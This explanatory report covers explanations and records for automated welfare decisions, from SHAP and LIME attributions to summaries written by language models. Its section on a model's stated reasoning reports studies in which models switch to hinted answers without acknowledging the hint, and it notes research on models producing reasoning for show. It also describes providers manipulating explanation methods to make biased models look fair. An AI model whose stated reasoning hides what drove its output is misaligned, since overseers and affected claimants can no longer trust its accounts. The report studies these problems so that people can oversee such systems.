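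The Court of Justice has accepted that a counterfactual can be a sufficient explanation in some cases, so it matters which of a hundred possible counterfactuals an agency gives. The agency could pick one that suggests the applicant is at fault and leave out one that reveals its own error. Rudin objects that the smallest change also differs from person to person. Reducing debt by $1,000 might be easy for one applicant and very hard for another, and the model has no information about which.

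### Methods that disagree

People who use these methods at work often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often run into such conflicts. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusal of a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another.

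Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models and datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the factors tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has more factors, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regressions.

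In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME gives the on-time claimant a slope of +0.9 and SHAP gives an attribution of −0.27, and both are right because they measure different things. The conflict over bankruptcy could have a similar explanation. But a caseworker who sees a plus sign on one screen and a minus sign on another can't be expected to work that out. An agency has to either state what each method measures or use only one.

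### Explanations that a provider can manipulate

A provider can also influence an explanation deliberately. Krishna and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues showed LIME and SHAP to be vulnerable to attacks that make a biased model look fair. Bordt and colleagues explain that such attacks exploit the way many explanation methods run the model on artificial cases unlike any real person. A provider can change how the model treats those cases, which changes the explanation without changing decisions about real people.

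A dishonest supplier could not hide discrimination in the council's model, because three yes-or-no factors allow only eight kinds of claim, and anyone can check all eight. A model with a hundred factors has far more possible combinations than the council will ever have claimants, so the supplier could give normal-looking outputs for the artificial combinations and discriminate on the real ones.

The provider may be able to change which factors an explanation highlights without cheating. In a simple example by Bordt and colleagues, switching the reference data from one population group to the entire dataset moved almost all of the attribution from one factor to another. They also trained two different models that agreed on 94% of their predictions and found that the SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On a breast cancer dataset, it was hard to tell the explanations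 of an accurate model from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues build a legal argument on these results. The law often requires explanations so that people can challenge decisions, which means the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so a provider can choose the explanation that suits it and a court can't show that the choice was wrong. If an examiner is allowed to run the model, testing it directly is better than studying the provider's explanations.

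The paper discusses an early draft of the AI Act, so its reading of the provisions is out of date, but its technical argument doesn't depend on the draft. The argument applies most clearly when the council answers a claimant or a supplier answers the council. It is weaker inside the benefits office, because the manager and the data team mostly want the same thing. Interests can differ even there, as in Allegheny County, where administrators kept information from their own staff because they feared manipulation.

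An agency could limit the choice of explanations by fixing and publishing the method, its settings and the reference group before it scores any claims. Nobody could then pick a convenient explanation for one claimant. Some other reasonable settings would still give a different answer, so this only partly answers Bordt and colleagues' objection.

### What an attribution can't establish

Attributions from SHAP and similar methods can be badly wrong as predictions of how a score would change if a factor changed, though officials may read them that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which score each factor's effect separately when the effects simply add together. If a model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, any attribution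 is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the case in question. An official who knows only the attribution can't rule out that guessing would be just as good a way to tell whether raising the factor would raise or lower the score.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if increasing a factor would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would.

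An attribution of zero is especially easy to misread as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the results. In the council's comparison with late reporters, the late report also gets zero, even though removing it would lift the flag.

Models that only add up weighted factors are an exception, because someone who knows the factors' averages can normally recover the weights. For example, dividing the late report's contribution of 0.63 by its distance from the average, 0.70, gives a weight of 0.9. This doesn't work when the distance is zero, as it is when the average covers only late reporters.

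For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model again. The council needs at most eight runs to learn everything about its model. In an example with ten factors that can take many values, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. A computer may do that quickly, but the agency's contract must allow that many runs of the supplier's model. The Allegheny call screener who wanted to remove items from the calculation was asking for a simple version of this method.

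### Recent tests of faithfulness

Newer tests show that faithfulness depends heavily on the data. Selbæk and Hammer reason that a good explanation should let someone rebuild the model's predictions, so they added up the effects each explanation described and compared the totals with the model's output on new cases. Across 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, the best method depended on whether the factors were related. SHAP did best on real data with related factors, while an older method that draws one average curve per factor did slightly better when the factors were independent.

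SHAP and LIME also did worse with related factors in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026). One of the paper's measures compares an explanation's ranking of the factors with their actual effect on the model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what a random ranking would score. SHAP scored about 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data, where the 11 chemical measurements are related. Welfare data are probably more like the wine data, since low income, frequent moves and irregular work often go together.

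*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that no method can fully solve this problem. Suppose the council added a fourth factor, "reminder letter sent", which nearly always accompanies a late income report. Two versions of the model could then be equally accurate, with one relying mainly on the late report and the other on the letter. If the ranking of factors correctly describes whichever version is in use, it has to change when the council switches versions. It can stay the same without being wrong about one version only if it leaves these two factors unranked relative to each other. The council might sensibly group them together on the screen.

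An explanation can stay the same when someone repeats the calculation or changes the case slightly, and still misrepresent the factors behind a score. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME was the most robust of three methods but had low faithfulness. SHAP was more stable than LIME in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, so which of the two ranks as more stable depends on the test.

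The tests themselves can be faulty. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations and found that two established kinds of quality measure failed to detect the damage or even scored the damaged version higher. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that, for one popular type of model, removing the three factors that SHAP ranked highest gave a fidelity score of 0.620, the same as removing 82 factors. Perhaps the top three had nearly all the influence on the model's output, or perhaps the test couldn't tell important factors from unimportant ones. When a supplier advertises a faithfulness score, an agency should ask whether random or scrambled explanations score worse.

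### Should agencies choose readable models instead?

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for important decisions. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, the agency could use the explanation in place of the model. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the official doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

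She also argues that agencies don't usually have to give up accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let her team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing methods did.

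Using fewer factors also reduces data-entry mistakes. Rudin points out that if people enter more than 130 factors per form and get 1% wrong, over half of all forms will contain an error. Assuming independent errors and exactly 130 factors, about 73% of forms would contain an error, compared with about 3% for the council's three factors. An official who can read the model can also see what it leaves out. Rudin reports that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges who use it don't know this.

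The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, so it doesn't fully support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 kinds of readable model, calls the evidence on their performance limited.

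A more practical objection is that short rule lists are difficult to build, and Rudin accepts part of it. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, although software solved the Broward County example in under a minute. Analysts also need to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful factors, and many organisations don't have such people. Suppliers have little reason to offer these lists, since customers are unlikely to pay a licence fee for three short rules.

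Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain important decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable ones are. A council could adopt the weaker rule by writing it into its contracts, and would then know how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a readable model. Suppose that, for every 500 flagged claimants, an opaque model would spare 5 more from a needless investigation, while a readable model would help caseworkers catch 20 matching errors, such as a wrong address, by showing them the factors. The readable model would then be the better choice, even though the opaque one is more accurate in tests. If the numbers were reversed, the council should choose the opaque model.

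### Influence, cause and legal reason

Even a perfect account of the model shows only what influenced the score, not whether late reporting causes incorrect claims. Irregular work might cause both. Reminding everyone to report on time would then lower their scores without making their claims more correct. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a disease from facts such as age and blood pressure. An explanation could identify age as the reason when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded.

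An explanation can even include a factor that the model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, included race in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that they may have been wrong. Age and criminal history were related to race in the data, so race could help predict the scores without being an input. A score calculated without race can still put one group at a disadvantage, but an agency would have to check for that separately by comparing outcomes between groups.

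A large attribution does not justify a decision either. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law requires a justification of automated decisions rather than an account of how the system reached them. The late income report added 0.63 to the claimant's log-odds, and it may be a good reason to ask for payslips. But if the employer caused the delay and the benefit rules excuse that, the late report is not a reason to stop the payments, however much it raised the score.

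## Can the factors behind a language model's advice be traced?

The council's scoring model uses the same three facts about every claim, so anyone can list its factors. There is no such list for a language model, because it is given different text for each claim. Its training also affects what it writes. Because the output is prose, what counts as a factor depends on which part of the output someone asks about. A letter in the file could change the recommendation but not the description of the claimant's income. It's also unclear whether to count the whole letter as the factor or just one sentence in it.

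Suppose that, before the manager closed the claim, a language model had summarised the claimant's 40-page file for her:

> The claimant changed address recently, reported March wages in May and corrected a form. Investigation recommended.

The summary does not mention page 12 or page 31 of the file. Page 12 is an old note by a caseworker who found the claimant "evasive". Page 31 is a letter from the employer, who explains that a payroll failure delayed the March payslip.

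Each statement in the summary matches an entry in the file, so the manager could check them all and still miss the letter. A scoring model also leaves out most of a file, but it leaves out the same things for every claimant, so the council can list them once. A language model can leave out different things from each file, and its summary doesn't show the reader what is missing. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with the court of Tang China, where the officials who carried reports to the emperor came to decide which ones he saw first. They didn't need to falsify anything to affect his decisions. If a report of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it played no part in that decision.

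### Citations to retrieved documents

Many tools search a collection of documents, pass the best matches to the language model and have it cite them. To check a summary produced this way, the manager opens each cited passage and decides whether it supports the statement, which takes a couple of minutes for three statements. She also has to read through the file to see whether the summary is missing anything important, and this is the work the summary was meant to save her.

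If a citation passes the check, the manager knows that the record supports the statement, but not whether the model used the passage. A model can produce a sentence from patterns in its training and attach a document that happens to fit. The check is enough if she only wants to rely on the fact, but it doesn't explain why the model recommended an investigation.

Tools that retrieve documents still produce *hallucinations*, meaning false or unsupported statements. Niu cites a 2024 study that found them at rates of roughly 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Newer tools may do better. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, writes that hallucination rates have fallen steadily, and that the fair comparison is with the error rate of human officials, which is probably higher than people expect. Users don't always check what the tools produce. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023),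 a US lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarised asylum interviews from real case files and saved staff about 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. That figure doesn't measure how often the remaining summaries left out something that mattered to the claim.

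### The model's own stated reasoning

Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Reading it takes the manager almost no effort. In this case, it might mention the two-month delay in reporting income, which sounds reasonable, and omit the note that called the claimant evasive, even if that note had changed the recommendation.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how often this kind of omission happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer,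 so a detailed explanation is not necessarily complete.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text made models switch answers 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the reasoning in these cases, and it classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

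In Young's second set of judgments, a keyword search counted any reasoning that used words typical of the hint, and three other models judged the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
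| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as grounds for the answer. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then presents the choice as independent could pass the first test but fail the second. A supplier that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore have to explain what it counted as faithful. Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, far above the 39% in the Anthropic study, and attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

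The first two rows matter most to a benefits office, because its files often contain other people's opinions and earlier decisions. The caseworker's note is more like the professor's belief than a stolen answer key. The percentages come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from benefit files, so they don't apply directly.

Which text the agency keeps also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint, but part of the gap may exist simply because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Whatever the cause, an agency that stores only the final answers loses most of this evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported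 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what these tests measure. It tests three small and medium-sized models and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against word searches, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Any explanation leaves things out, so the paper is right that an omission doesn't always make an account false. But this doesn't help the manager much. If the note changed the recommendation, she needs to know about it, even if the rest of the explanation is accurate.

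### Changing the input and running the model again

Young's test compared two runs, one with the hint and one without. The council can test a document in the file the same way. To find out whether the caseworker's note on page 12 affected the recommendation, it can delete that page and run the model again.

Each version needs repeated runs, because a model's wording and sometimes its conclusion vary by chance. Suppose the model recommends an investigation in 14 of 20 runs with the full file and in 5 of 20 without the note, a drop from 70% to 25%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 14 percentage points. The drop is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation, which indicates that the note was a factor.

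If the council puts the note back and deletes the employer's letter instead, the model recommends an investigation in 15 of 20 runs. Deleting the letter seems to make almost no difference, which suggests that it had little influence on the model's advice. But with so few runs, a real effect of 20 percentage points is still possible. To measure the effect to within about 10 points, the council would need roughly 160 runs of each version.

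Deleting a piece of text and rerunning the model gives the most direct evidence that the text changed the output. It needs no access to the inside of the model, and computer time is usually cheap compared with an official's time. But the number of runs grows quickly. If the council deletes one document at a time from a file of 30, it has 31 versions to test, including the complete file, which makes 620 runs at 20 per version. Two documents can also contain the same information, such as an address change that appears in both the flag and a housing record. Deleting only one might then change nothing, even though deleting both would change the output. There are 435 pairs to test, and testing every combination, as an exact Shapley calculation for a score requires, would take over a billion versions.

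Some practical problems can spoil the test. A search tool may replace the removed document with another, so the council measures the effect of swapping documents rather than removing one. If the supplier has replaced the model since the decision, the new runs test a different system. The council can also test only the influences it thinks of. Young's design had a similar weakness. It included only one run without a hint for each question, so a model that switched to the hinted answer for another reason still counted as influenced.

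The method works best on many files at once. The council could take 500 old files, change only the claimants' names, and see whether foreign-sounding names lead to more recommended investigations. Even a careful manager could not discover this from one summary. Caputo proposes a related check, which compares a model's explanation of a decision with its behaviour in similar cases. If a summary gives the late income report as the reason to investigate, the model should recommend investigation less often in similar files where the report was on time.

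### Inspecting the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes between reading the file and writing the summary. This evidence is useful partly because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that used this approach to identify models that had settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show.

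*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including ones it may never write down. Gurnee and colleagues call these representations the J-space. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic's experiments indicate that these representations help cause the model's answers on such tasks.

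For the benefit claim, a specialist could apply the lens at the point where the model writes "Investigation recommended" and look for a concept such as dishonesty. Finding it would show that the concept was active, but not that it changed the recommendation. To test that, the specialist would have to suppress the concept inside the model and see whether the recommendation changed.

The note could still have had an effect even if the lens found nothing. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts. When researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still interacted normally but lost its more demanding abilities. Summarising a file probably draws on both the J-space and processes outside it. The council would also have to test the lens on its own files, because success with countries and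 capitals doesn't show how reliably it would detect suspicion of a claimant.

Lack of access is the larger obstacle for most agencies. The specialist needs the model's internal numbers, which an agency that rents a commercial model normally doesn't get. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so an agency that runs its own model could try the method. For now, the method is suited to an audit or a serious dispute, and a manager with ten minutes per claim can't use it.

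### Recording which sources the system left out

An agency can learn something about omissions without looking inside the model. Niu proposes that systems giving important advice keep a record of *negative provenance*, meaning the sources that did not reach the model. The record would distinguish between passages the model received, passages the search found but ranked too low, and passages the system cut because the text was too long. It would also include the search query, the version of the document collection and the cut-off for inclusion. Excluded items would need only brief details, such as a date, a similarity score and a standard code for why they were excluded.

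In the benefit claim, the record might show that the search ranked the employer's letter ninth and passed only the top eight passages to the model. The manager would then know that the model never received the letter, and could open page 31 herself. If the record shows that the model did receive it, the model left it out when writing the advice, and the council could rerun the model with the letter moved to the front of the file.

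Niu suggests a similar record for welfare and fraud systems, showing which data sources they included, excluded or gave less weight. An auditor could count how often employers' letters fall below the cut-off, which would reveal a fault that looks like bad luck in any single case.

The proposed list of exclusions can't include a letter that nobody scanned, and in a large collection it may also miss relevant documents that the search never retrieved as candidates. Officials wouldn't read a long list, so the system would have to highlight the few exclusions near the cut-off. Niu describes the design but doesn't test whether it helps officials notice more omissions.

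### US agencies that draft rules with language models

The same problems arise on a larger scale when an agency writes rules for a whole industry. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a January 2026 report by the news organisation ProPublica that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. Officials apparently believed that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He reportedly wanted rules that were "good enough", not necessarily very good. These statements describe a plan, so they don't show what the drafts are like.

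When a US agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and justify the final version. As Ascher explains, a court can strike the rule down if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. So an omission can make a rule unlawful even if every sentence in it is correct.

If an agency used a language model to draft a rule on pipeline inspections, checking the citations would expose an invented study but would miss a real study of old pipes that was left out because the search ranked it too low. A record of excluded sources could alert a reviewer to that study. The agency could also remove an industry group's comment and run the model again to see how much the draft depended on the comment. The model's own account of its reasons would be weaker evidence than the record or the second run.

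Details in public comments can also be omitted. Caputo notes that a recent air quality rule drew 700,000 comments, and suggests that AI could group comments by issue so that the agency can answer each group. This could save a great deal of time, and many comments are identical form letters anyway. But an engineer's letter about a particular valve may be grouped with general complaints about safety. The agency would need to read a sample of letters from each group to find out how often this happens.

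Some staff at the Department of Transportation feared their job would become proofreading. Niu describes a precedent from Ming China, where secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document that reached the emperor. He could reject it, but then he had to work out a reply himself, so he usually approved it. An official with a fluent 200-page draft is in a similar position, because adding a missing argument means going back to the evidence. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern by July 2026 that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

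### Does AI-assisted administration need a new kind of record?

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Caputo argues that when an advanced model makes a decision, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret. If a court asks the agency to explain the output in ordinary terms, the agency may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model produced it.

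Caputo would therefore add a "Model and System Dossier" to the ordinary record. It would document the system's purpose, data, tests, monitoring and changes, as well as any explanations the system can produce and their known limits. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system properly, though people could still challenge specific flaws. An update that significantly changed the system's outcomes or reasoning would require public notice and an explanation of its expected effects.

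Others could answer that the law already has a suitable test, under which an official who checks the evidence and adopts the reasons as her own is responsible for them, whether a junior colleague or a language model wrote the first draft. Kroll notes that nobody demands a full causal account of an official's thinking, and Caputo concedes that people often can't report accurately what influenced them. Ascher's argument supports a demanding version of this test, in which an agency should independently confirm that the reasoning in a rule is comprehensive, cogent and reliable. That could take about as much human work as writing a rule the ordinary way. Ascher calls the legal arguments reasonable but untested, and also wants agencies to disclose when they have used AI.

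The test of checked reasons is better for a single decision, provided the official has checked the underlying evidence. A dossier could show that the model leaves out letters from employers in 8% of files, but not whether it left one out of this file. An agency needs the dossier when it uses summaries so that officials don't have to read everything. It is then relying on the system's general performance, and only tests across many files can show whether that reliance is justified.

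Caputo accepts that the dossier could become one more layer of paperwork, and writes that the proposal fails if the cost of oversight grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. Avoiding this depends on agencies being able to reuse audits across many decisions.

The manager could write that she closed the benefit claim because the address belonged to somebody else and the employer had caused the delay. If she has read both documents, these reasons hold whatever the model did. But if she has read only the summary, she can't give the second reason, because she doesn't know the letter exists.

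## What should the documentation and the record of each decision contain?

The *decision record*, the file for one decision, should show which pages of the claim file the manager opened. This information doesn't belong in a description of the model. If somebody asks a year later whether the manager knew about an employer's letter when she closed the claim, the council can't answer unless it saved which pages she opened.

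### Documents about the system

Several formats exist for describing a system. A *datasheet* explains why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it may be used for. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the people who collect the data often can't complete a datasheet alone, because others clean and use the data later. A *model card* describes a trained model, including its intended use and its performance for different groups.

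In *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) propose a *system card*, which shows the results of an audit of a whole decision system. It has 56 criteria in a grid, with rows for data, model, code and system, and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. They took the criteria from published research and discussed them with a group of experts.

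An *impact assessment* describes the harm a system could do and how the agency plans to prevent it. A *public register* lists the AI systems that public bodies use, so that anyone can look them up.

| Document | A question it can answer about the council's system |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | Which past claims did the council use to train the model? |
| Model card | How often is the model wrong about self-employed people? |
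| System card | How did the whole system do in an audit? |
| Impact assessment | What harm did the council expect, and what did it plan to do about it? |
| Public register | Does the council use such a system, and who is responsible for it? |
| Decision record | Why did the manager close this claim? |

A decision record can stay short if it refers to the other documents by version. For example, a record that lists "model 2.1" doesn't need to include the error rates, because readers can find them in the model card for that version.

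### Records at each stage

Cobbe and colleagues propose *reviewability*, a method for working out which records an agency needs. They base it on English administrative law, in which judges usually examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was the best one. The method divides the decision-making process into four stages with twelve steps.

| Stage | Steps | Records the council could keep |
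|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why it wanted a model, how caseworkers chose claims before, the contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past claims it used, how it defined "recent", the weights, the test results |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, inputs and scores, what officials did, what happened to the claimant |
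| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the council repaired, who received which records |

For each step, the agency works out who may have to account for it and to whom, because a court reviewing one claim needs different records from an auditor checking the model. Cobbe and colleagues want the records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them.

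Some useful records describe rejected options. Cobbe and colleagues describe a US model for predicting reoffending that critics called racially biased. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. These two definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so an agency has to choose one and should record which it chose and why.

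The records must also show what people actually did. Caseworkers may have instructions in the council's manual to open the source entry for every factor, while the access log shows that hardly any of them do. Cobbe and colleagues did not test their framework in an agency, and they leave the format of individual records to future guidance.

### Provenance and versions

*Provenance* is where a piece of information came from and what people or software did to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes PROV, a general model for describing provenance. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) explains PROV's three building blocks. *Entities* are things such as documents and decisions. *Activities*, such as a review, use or produce entities. *Agents* are the people or models responsible.

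The history of the flagged claim starts with another person's entry in the housing register, which is an entity. The matching software attached this entry to the claim, an activity that set the input for a recent address change to 1. The model used the three inputs to produce the score of 0.67, and the manager used the score and the caseworker's check to make her decision. Each activity is linked to the agent responsible for it, which is the data team for the matching and the manager for the decision.

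Staff can trace the score back to the incorrect housing entry. Tracing forwards may be even more useful. Once the council knows that the software matched two people by name and year of birth alone, it can list every other claim that used data from the same kind of match. Without these links, staff would have to reopen every flagged claim.

To reproduce the 0.67, the council needs the three inputs as they were when the model ran, the weights in version 2.1, and the code that turns dates into ones and zeros. The code is easy to forget. If the council shortened its definition of "recent" from six months to three, a rerun could turn the same date into a 0 instead of a 1.

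The simplest safeguard is never to overwrite anything. When somebody corrects an address, the system keeps the old entry alongside the new one, and every version of the model has its own number. The council can test this by rerunning 20 old claims each month and comparing the results with the saved scores. A difference would mean that something had changed without a record.

Rebuilding the model also requires the training data and the settings the developers used. The council would need these to find out why late reporting has a weight of 0.9, but not to reproduce a score. A language model may produce a different summary each time it runs, so the council has to save each summary, along with the model version, the instructions and the passages the model received.

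### Ten questions for a decision record

An agency could save all of this and still not know why the manager closed the claim. According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but often lose the step between them, such as which rule somebody applied. Brandes calls a decision record *sufficient* if it is true and if somebody who sees nothing except the record and its sources could explain the outcome, tell how far to rely on it, work through the decision again and challenge it. The record has to answer ten questions:

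- What did somebody assert, and who was it?
- Why was the matter not already settled?
- What material did the decision rest on?
- Who or what decided?
- Which rule applied, and how?
- What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
- What does the result not establish?
- What must stay true for the result to hold?
- Can somebody repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
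- On what grounds, and where, can somebody challenge it?

Case files often leave out what a result does not establish. A decision not to investigate a claim doesn't show that the claim is correct, but a colleague who later sees "closed" may assume that somebody checked everything and miss an overpayment.

Whoever makes a decision should record it at the time, because a reader can't tell an accurate account written months later from a rationalisation. A score that nobody has acted on needs only an ordinary log entry, not a decision record.

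Brandes had already designed a computer format for such records and tested how many defects software could find in them. Starting from three invented records, Brandes made 164 faulty versions with one defect each. The format's built-in check rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had defects such as blank answers or a rule that relied on evidence missing from the record. It also accepted a record with no claim, rule, reason or route of challenge. Three extra checks caught all 113, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so this doesn't show how well the checks would work on real records.

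Checking only the record can't show whether its entries are true. Brandes rewrote one record to hide a disagreement between reviewers, and the altered record passed every check. A caseworker could also tick "source entry opened" without opening it. The housing system's access log would show this, because the caseworker doesn't write that log.

A bad decision is easier to deal with when the record of it is honest. Suppose a manager finds that only the corrected form was an error, cancels the flag, and writes that the score is now below the threshold. Anyone can redo the sum and see that the score is 0.52, which is not below the threshold.

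Brandes also examined 25 real records from 25 online platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires to give reasons when they restrict content. Eighteen of the records had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading 24 had none. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", which is French for "empty". A language model graded the records and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent second grader.

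Brandes did not test whether a sufficient record helps readers understand or challenge decisions, or whether organisations would adopt the format. Brandes also does not claim that the format meets any legal duty.

### Keeping the advice that a reviewer rejects

If officials overwrite the advice, later readers may not be able to see what was wrong with it. Akhtar and Freeman designed a system that keeps the original. AI agents suggest labels for equipment data and support them with sourced arguments. A reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments before the system saves a label. Rejected arguments stay in the record with the reviewer's name and reason.

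In an invented example, a ventilation unit has either a faulty sensor or a loose linkage. The system gives the sensor a score of 0.907, partly because a service bulletin mentions this kind of fault, and the linkage a score of 0.839. A reviewer rejects the bulletin because it covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999 and this unit's number ends in 2407. The reviewer then adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor had not fixed the unit. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, and the system chooses the linkage.

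Like the bulletin, the address entry is a genuine document about something else. If the council deleted the entry, nobody could see why the system had flagged the claim. The record should keep the entry as a factor, mark it as rejected and explain why.

The council has less reason to copy the scores. They are not probabilities, and Akhtar and Freeman chose the starting values in this example to illustrate the method. In their software, every argument a reviewer adds gets a starting value of 0.85, however weak it is.

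The software ran the full process on one data point from an invented building, and the linkage example is a calculation with made-up data. The software also overwrites an argument when a reviewer edits it twice, although the design calls for a history that nobody can change. Akhtar and Freeman did not measure the effect on reviewers' workload or the quality of their decisions.

### The record of the flagged claim

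Suppose the manager can't edit the housing data, so the flag stays in the system and she has to override it. Her record could look like this.

| Item | Entry | Must the council save it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the council investigate this claim? | No, the case file shows it |
| Recent address change: 1 | Housing entry 7702, which software matched by name and year of birth | Yes, a correction may remove the link |
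| Late income report: 1 | March wages, reported in May (income form) | No, if the dated form stays on file |
| Corrected form: 1 | The claimant corrected the rent (both versions of the form) | Yes, the new version may replace the old one |
| Model | Version 2.1, run on 12 June at 9:14 | Yes |
| Score | 0.67 | No, if the inputs and the model survive |
| Threshold | 0.50, which the head of benefits set to match the number of investigators | Yes, especially the reason |
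| Explanation on screen | The score, the threshold, the three factors with their weights, and the language model's summary | Yes |
| Caseworker's check | Opened entry 7702 at 10:05 and found a different date of birth | Yes |
| Pages the manager opened | The summary and entry 7702 | Yes |
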